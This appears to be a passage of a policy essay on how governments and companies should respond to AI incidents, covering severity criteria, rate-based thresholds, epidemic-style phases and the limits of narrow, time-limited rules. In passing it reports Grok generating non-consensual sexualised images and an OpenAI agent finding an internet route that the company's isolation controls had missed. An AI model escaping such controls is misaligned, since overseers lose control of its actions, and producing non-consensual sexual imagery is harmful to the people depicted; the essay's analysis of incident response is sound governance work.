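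Gomez and colleagues' criteria did worse on harms that build up. At the peak of the Grok scandal, the chatbot was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour without the subjects' consent. Gomez and colleagues judged that one image might score two or three on a five-point severity scale, too low to trigger anything. The case met their criteria only because one of them groups incidents with the same cause. The scandal still scored only three in several categories of harm, and the scale could not add those scores together.

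Gomez and colleagues found similar gaps in existing law. By their reading, California's SB 53 sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so a breach that moderately harmed 10,000 people could fall below it. Under both SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act, action mostly comes after harm has occurred. They favour acting earlier when little time remains to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results. World Health Organization rules offer a precedent by requiring countries to report even one case of smallpox.

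Some harms have no clear beginning or end. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of possible psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, which Gomez and colleagues put at about 500,000 people. If any such case triggered an emergency, the emergency would be permanent. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud and act when losses exceed a set tolerance. An unusual change in the rate of cases would then trigger an emergency.

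Gomez and colleagues chose the ten cases and applied the criteria themselves, knowing how each case had turned out. They were also looking for missed incidents, so the exercise provides little evidence of how many false alarms the criteria would raise. An institution worried about overreaction needs figures for both missed incidents and false alarms.

Rates are hard to measure too. Abraham and colleagues point out that reported incidents can rise because of more danger, more use or more news coverage. If incidents double while use triples, the rate has fallen by a third, even if headlines report the doubling. They propose sorting each type of incident into one of six phases, as health agencies do with epidemics, from "no evidenced occurrence" through rapid growth to "rare and mitigated". Each phase would have its own responses, such as closer monitoring at the start and compulsory reporting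 or audits later. They found that statistics alone could not reliably identify the phase, so a panel of experts would have to decide.

Expert judgement is slower than applying a fixed threshold, but without it, whoever has influence may decide. Richards and colleagues found tentative signs that organisations harmed by AI get more substantial responses than individual users do. Written criteria could at least make such inequality easier to notice.

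### Four features and their limits

The better responses tend to be narrow, have an end date or a condition for ending, exempt the people who would lose most, and follow criteria written beforehand. None of these features is reliable on its own.

A narrow rule makes sense when the cause of a problem is known. Microsoft had reason to suspect long chats, and California knew that Waymo's cars had trouble at a freeway closure. OpenAI's August controls were also fairly specific, with stronger isolation for risky jobs and fewer routes to the internet, but an agent found a route that OpenAI had missed. When nobody understands how a failure happened, a short, broad pause may be safer than a precise rule based on a wrong diagnosis.

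An end date makes policymakers revisit a restriction, but it doesn't ensure that they decide well. California barred police from using facial recognition on body cameras for three years from 2020. Legislators failed to pass an extension, so the ban lapsed at the start of 2023. A condition can work better than a date if someone trustworthy checks whether it has been met, as Italy's data protection authority did with ChatGPT. New York's moratorium has an end date but no such condition.

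Exemptions protect people such as the New York pupil who types with his eyes, but they can also bring back the risk the policy was meant to reduce. In 2023 Samsung in effect exempted its chip division, which held the company's most valuable secrets, from its ChatGPT block, and all three reported leaks then happened in that division. The people who most want an exemption are often those who would use the tool most, so the institution should ask what they would put into it as well as what they would lose without it.

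Criteria written in advance guard against panic and against what Leicht and Phillips-Robins call "governance by streetlight", in which officials deal with whatever dangers they happen to hear about. But people can write criteria only for dangers they have imagined. Most of OpenAI's framework for dangerous abilities dated from 2023, when many of the risks were theoretical, according to Axios. Before July 2026, OpenAI's monitoring concentrated on the work it considered most risky and did not cover every training or test run in which models used tools. The company began to rewrite the framework after the attack.
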